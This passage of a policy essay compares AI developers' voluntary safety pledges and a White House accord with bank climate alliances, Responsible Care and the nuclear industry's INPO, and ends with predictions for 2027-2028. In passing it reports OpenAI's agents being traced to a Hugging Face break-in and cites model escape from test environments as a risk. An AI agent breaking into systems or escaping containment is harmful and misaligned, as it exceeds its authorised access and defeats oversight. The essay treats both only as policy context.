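Survey statisticians use a formula for this problem. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

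*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent cases. With no correlation, six banks count as six. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between the banks' decisions, but they were competitors with similar lawyers and the same critics in Congress, so it was probably high. If the six exits count as one, the rule of succession gives a forecast of 67 percent instead of 88.

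The diversity retreats add limited evidence to the climate cases, because the same administration put pressure on both kinds of pledge. The retreats from before the election are better evidence. The insurers' alliance lost many of its largest members under President Biden, and BP first cut its climate target in February 2023. These cases show that companies can weaken or abandon pledges without Trump in office, though Republican state officials were already pressing the insurers.

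Famous retreats also get too much weight. The NZBA had 144 members in October 2024, and Sierra Club still counted 134 after the North American banks had left. The alliance had lost about 7 percent of its members but 27 percent of its members' assets. The news covered the banks that left much more than the 134 that stayed.

Figures for the whole financial sector correct some of this bias. A survey by Husing and colleagues found that a rising share of financial companies had net-zero targets for their portfolios, and that 21 percent had interim targets in 2025. Among banks, 31 percent either restricted coal financing or provided none. However, some retreats get too little attention, because a bank that keeps its target but lends more to oil companies does not announce the change. News coverage therefore probably exaggerates how many companies left alliances and misses some changes in practice.

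AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the end of Anthropic's pause commitment attracted far more attention than the safeguards the company kept.

### Which causes act on AI developers

Legal threats pushed banks and contractors to retreat from their pledges, but they give AI developers reasons both to keep and to abandon theirs. California can fine a large developer that ignores its own published framework, whereas banks faced legal risk for keeping their commitments. But a joint slowdown by AI developers would probably carry more antitrust risk than the climate alliances did, and subscribers have already sued over an alleged slowdown, though it may not exist.

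Organizations that check pledges can also face legal challenges. In July 2025 the Science Based Targets initiative said it would stop approving the targets of financial companies that fund new oil, gas or coal projects. Less than three weeks later, according to Trellis, the attorneys general of 23 states accused it of violating antitrust law. METR and the other AI evaluators have avoided this problem so far because they report their findings and do not withhold approval from companies that sell certain products. Auditors under the White House accord could be more exposed to antitrust accusations if its signatories agree on a standard that a model must meet before release.

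Pressure through federal contracts is a weaker threat to safety testing than it was to diversity programs, because no agency has demanded that a developer test less, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic strengthen a safeguard. But the threat to limits on military use is at least as strong as it was to diversity programs. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from work with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon itself, while IBM, Deloitte and Lockheed Martin paid modest settlements over their diversity programs.

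AI developers are probably under more financial pressure to break a pledge when it requires a pause. A bank that turns away a coal company loses one client and keeps its other business, but a developer that holds back its best model delays its main product while its rivals release theirs. Tests and published reports cost much less, and they help a developer find faults that its customers would also notice. The premise that AI pledges will become more expensive to keep is therefore convincing for long pauses but doubtful for testing.

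The example of competitors matters more in a small industry. One bank's departure from an alliance of 144 changed little by itself, but if OpenAI left the six-company accord, the accord would no longer restrain one of the other members' main rivals. Companies can copy each other's promises as well as their retreats, as Altman did with Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators. Small groups also have the advantage that one member may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than its share. The economist Mancur Olson described this advantage, and King and Lenox use his work in their study of the chemical industry.

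AI safety pledges have weaker support among customers and shareholders than climate and diversity pledges, but stronger support among employees. Outside pressure used to be even weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand an explanation or impose a penalty. California's law has only partly changed this, because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes AI self-regulation as still depending on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

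The weakness of these groups would make AI pledges fall further only if supporters had slowed the earlier retreats, and there is little sign that they did. Trellis reports that PFZW, one of Europe's largest pension funds, said in September 2025 that it was withdrawing nearly $7 billion from BlackRock over the firm's lack of support for climate action. BlackRock still went on rejecting almost every environmental and social proposal. If a client with billions of dollars made so little difference, the lack of such a client cannot make AI pledges much weaker than climate pledges were.

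### Responsible Care and the lack of penalties

Older pledges avoid the problem that the climate and diversity retreats both followed the same election. The chemical and nuclear industries each set up a system to police themselves after an accident damaged the reputation of every company in the industry, but the two systems treated penalties very differently.

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. The industry's US trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own goals for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member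 that persistently ignored the codes, though it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

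Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than others of their size and type, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped. They were cautious about claiming that it did harm, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies.

Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could easily have presented this as a success for its program. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to companies outside the program. They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. The White House accord could have the same effect for AI developers, since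 xAI and Anthropic can both say they signed it.

A later study that used a different method, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

The same two economists found that Responsible Care worked much better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar ones outside the program, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent from the same starting level. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from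 pollution regulators made companies more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. That is debatable, because a company under such pressure might also repair old equipment.

The difference between pollution and accidents may be explained by who suffers. Pollution mostly harms people who live nearby, while an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers. Members therefore had a reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions even if nobody checked.

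AI safety pledges cover both harm to the developer and harm to other people. Theft of a model's weights hurts the developer directly, and so does a model's escape from a test environment if it leads to lawsuits and a halt in training. A terrorist who uses a model to help make a biological weapon mostly harms other people. If the chemical industry is a guide, voluntary promises should work better against theft and escapes than against misuse. But Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons while its written policy still required it to do so, which is one piece of evidence against this prediction.

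The weak result on pollution also resembles what happened in the NZBA. When Morgan Stanley loosened its target in 2024, the alliance's steering group discussed whether to allow it and what the consequences should be, according to the Bangkok Post. Morgan Stanley left about two months after the election. An association that hasn't agreed on a penalty before a powerful member breaks the rules will find it hard to create one afterwards. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can agree on.

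King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care eventually made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

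### How the nuclear operators made penalties work

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led US utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They understood that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. The standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), is named for this shared risk.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At that time about 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, examined each nuclear site every two years. The process lasted five to six weeks, and the inspectors graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president read out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and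 a 5 meant the plant had to shut down.

The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer, which the utilities own, charged less for plants with top grades and required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. A utility that ignored INPO could therefore lose money even if nothing went wrong.

INPO's power became clear at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors had reported serious problems from 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. When the utility did too little, INPO kept up the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then shut the plant down. An INPO panel sharply criticized the utility's recovery plan, and several of the utility's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

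Utilities have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed their workers to much less radiation. This is weaker evidence than the figures on Responsible Care, because every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also regulating the plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. However, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's own.

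The table compares the two systems with the promises AI developers have made.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI pledges at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 companies | 26 utilities in 2010 | Six in the White House accord |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities | Outside evaluators at two developers, with auditors due at all six |
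| Cost of failing | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, reports to the NRC | None in the accord, but fines in California for ignoring a published framework |
| Regulator that can shut a member down | Not part of the program | The NRC | No specialized one |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |

AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities mainly in that they are few and depend on each other's reputation. They are closer to the chemical companies in competition and penalties. Their technology also changes quickly, and oil executives gave the commission rapid technological change as one reason for doubting that they could copy INPO in full. Inspectors who visit every two years can keep up with a reactor that has run for decades, but an AI developer may release several new models between visits.

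The National Commission insisted that self-policing works only as a supplement to government. One of its examples was a voluntary program, started by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the danger of mortgage-backed investments. A voluntary accord that the White House supports could fail in the same way if no official can act on a bad audit.

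INPO was not powerful at first either. It took a few years to set up its inspections and nine years to show, at Peach Bottom, that it could help force out a company's leaders. Three months after the companies signed the AI accord, it is too early to dismiss it for lacking penalties.

### What favors AI pledges

With only a few leading developers, an agreement is easier to monitor, and there are fewer chances for one to make a disastrous mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning companies each decide separately whether a model is safe, the most optimistic one may release it even if the others would not. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 26 percent with six developers and about 64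 percent with 20.

This advantage may not last. Camacho reports that several nuclear startups have been reluctant to join INPO, and that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors took part in INPO's scheme for suppliers. One startup thought it too early to commit, and others said they might join later. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). New AI developers would have similar reasons to stay out of a costly safety agreement, because they have less of a reputation to protect and are further behind.

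AI developers can also suffer directly from their own failures, whereas banks with climate pledges hardly do. Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents within days, but no one can trace a flood to a particular loan. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work after such incidents, and the accord and the first embedded evaluators followed within four months.

Even so, a developer bears only part of the damage it causes. Trout argues that much of the trust lost through one company's carelessness can be lost by its competitors, so each company has an incentive to rely on the others' caution. He describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an INPO for AI, but says it has a very long way to go.

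Trout proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. The insurer could inspect the developers that own it and fund safety research, and the law could protect this cooperation from antitrust suits. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper. A handful of developers could never pay for the worst catastrophes, so the main benefit would be the inspections and the threat of losing cover. That threat works only if developers cannot operate without insurance, which is why the plan needs a law.

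Pledges can also lead to laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for the most advanced models, but could build what formal regulation would later need. Developers first wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, and California and New York have since passed laws requiring certain large developers to have one.

### Predictions for the next two years

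The explanations for the earlier retreats lead to different predictions, and events by the end of 2028 should help to choose between them.

| | If politics and legal threats matter most | If cost matters most | If imitation matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' remaining 2030 climate targets | US banks drop them soon after regulators act | Banks drop them as 2030 approaches, in Europe too | Several banks drop them within weeks of the first |
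| Outside evaluators at AI developers | They stay while the White House supports the accord | They stay until a finding would delay an important model | Anthropic and OpenAI restrict them at about the same time |
| Developers' promises to delay unsafe models | Companies weaken them if officials object to delays | Companies weaken them when a rival takes the lead | Companies copy the first large developer to change its wording |
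| Limits on military use | Companies follow the Pentagon's demands | Companies with little government revenue keep them | Companies accept the terms their rivals have accepted |

The complaint to the Comptroller is an early test of the first row. Political pressure will be the better explanation if regulators act and the four banks drop their targets in 2027, while cost will be the better explanation if the banks ignore the complaint and drop the targets in 2029. The Texas case could also help. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative now requires very little of its members, so if BlackRock and State Street win and still refuse to sign, fear of a lawsuit was probably not their only reason for staying out.

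If companies keep pledges mainly because some group can punish them for breaking them, AI developers that depend on scarce researchers who care about safety should keep more of their promises than developers whose staff care less. The clearest evidence for this view would be a company that broke a pledge, lost a large group of researchers over it, and then reinstated the pledge.

Developers may also be acting mainly because of recent incidents. If so, they would keep up their controls while people remember the break-ins of 2026 and relax them after a year or two without another. INPO has lasted for more than four decades without a second Three Mile Island, but it had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. AI developers have neither, so a 2027 without break-ins would test whether they keep their promises when no new incidents prompt them to.

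The hardest test would come if an evaluator gave a serious warning about a finished model while a competitor was ahead. If the developer delays the release for months without an order from a regulator, cost and competition matter less than the banks' climate targets suggest. If it releases the model on time and then narrows the evaluator's access, it will have followed Wells Fargo, which dropped its targets and also removed its climate disclosures.
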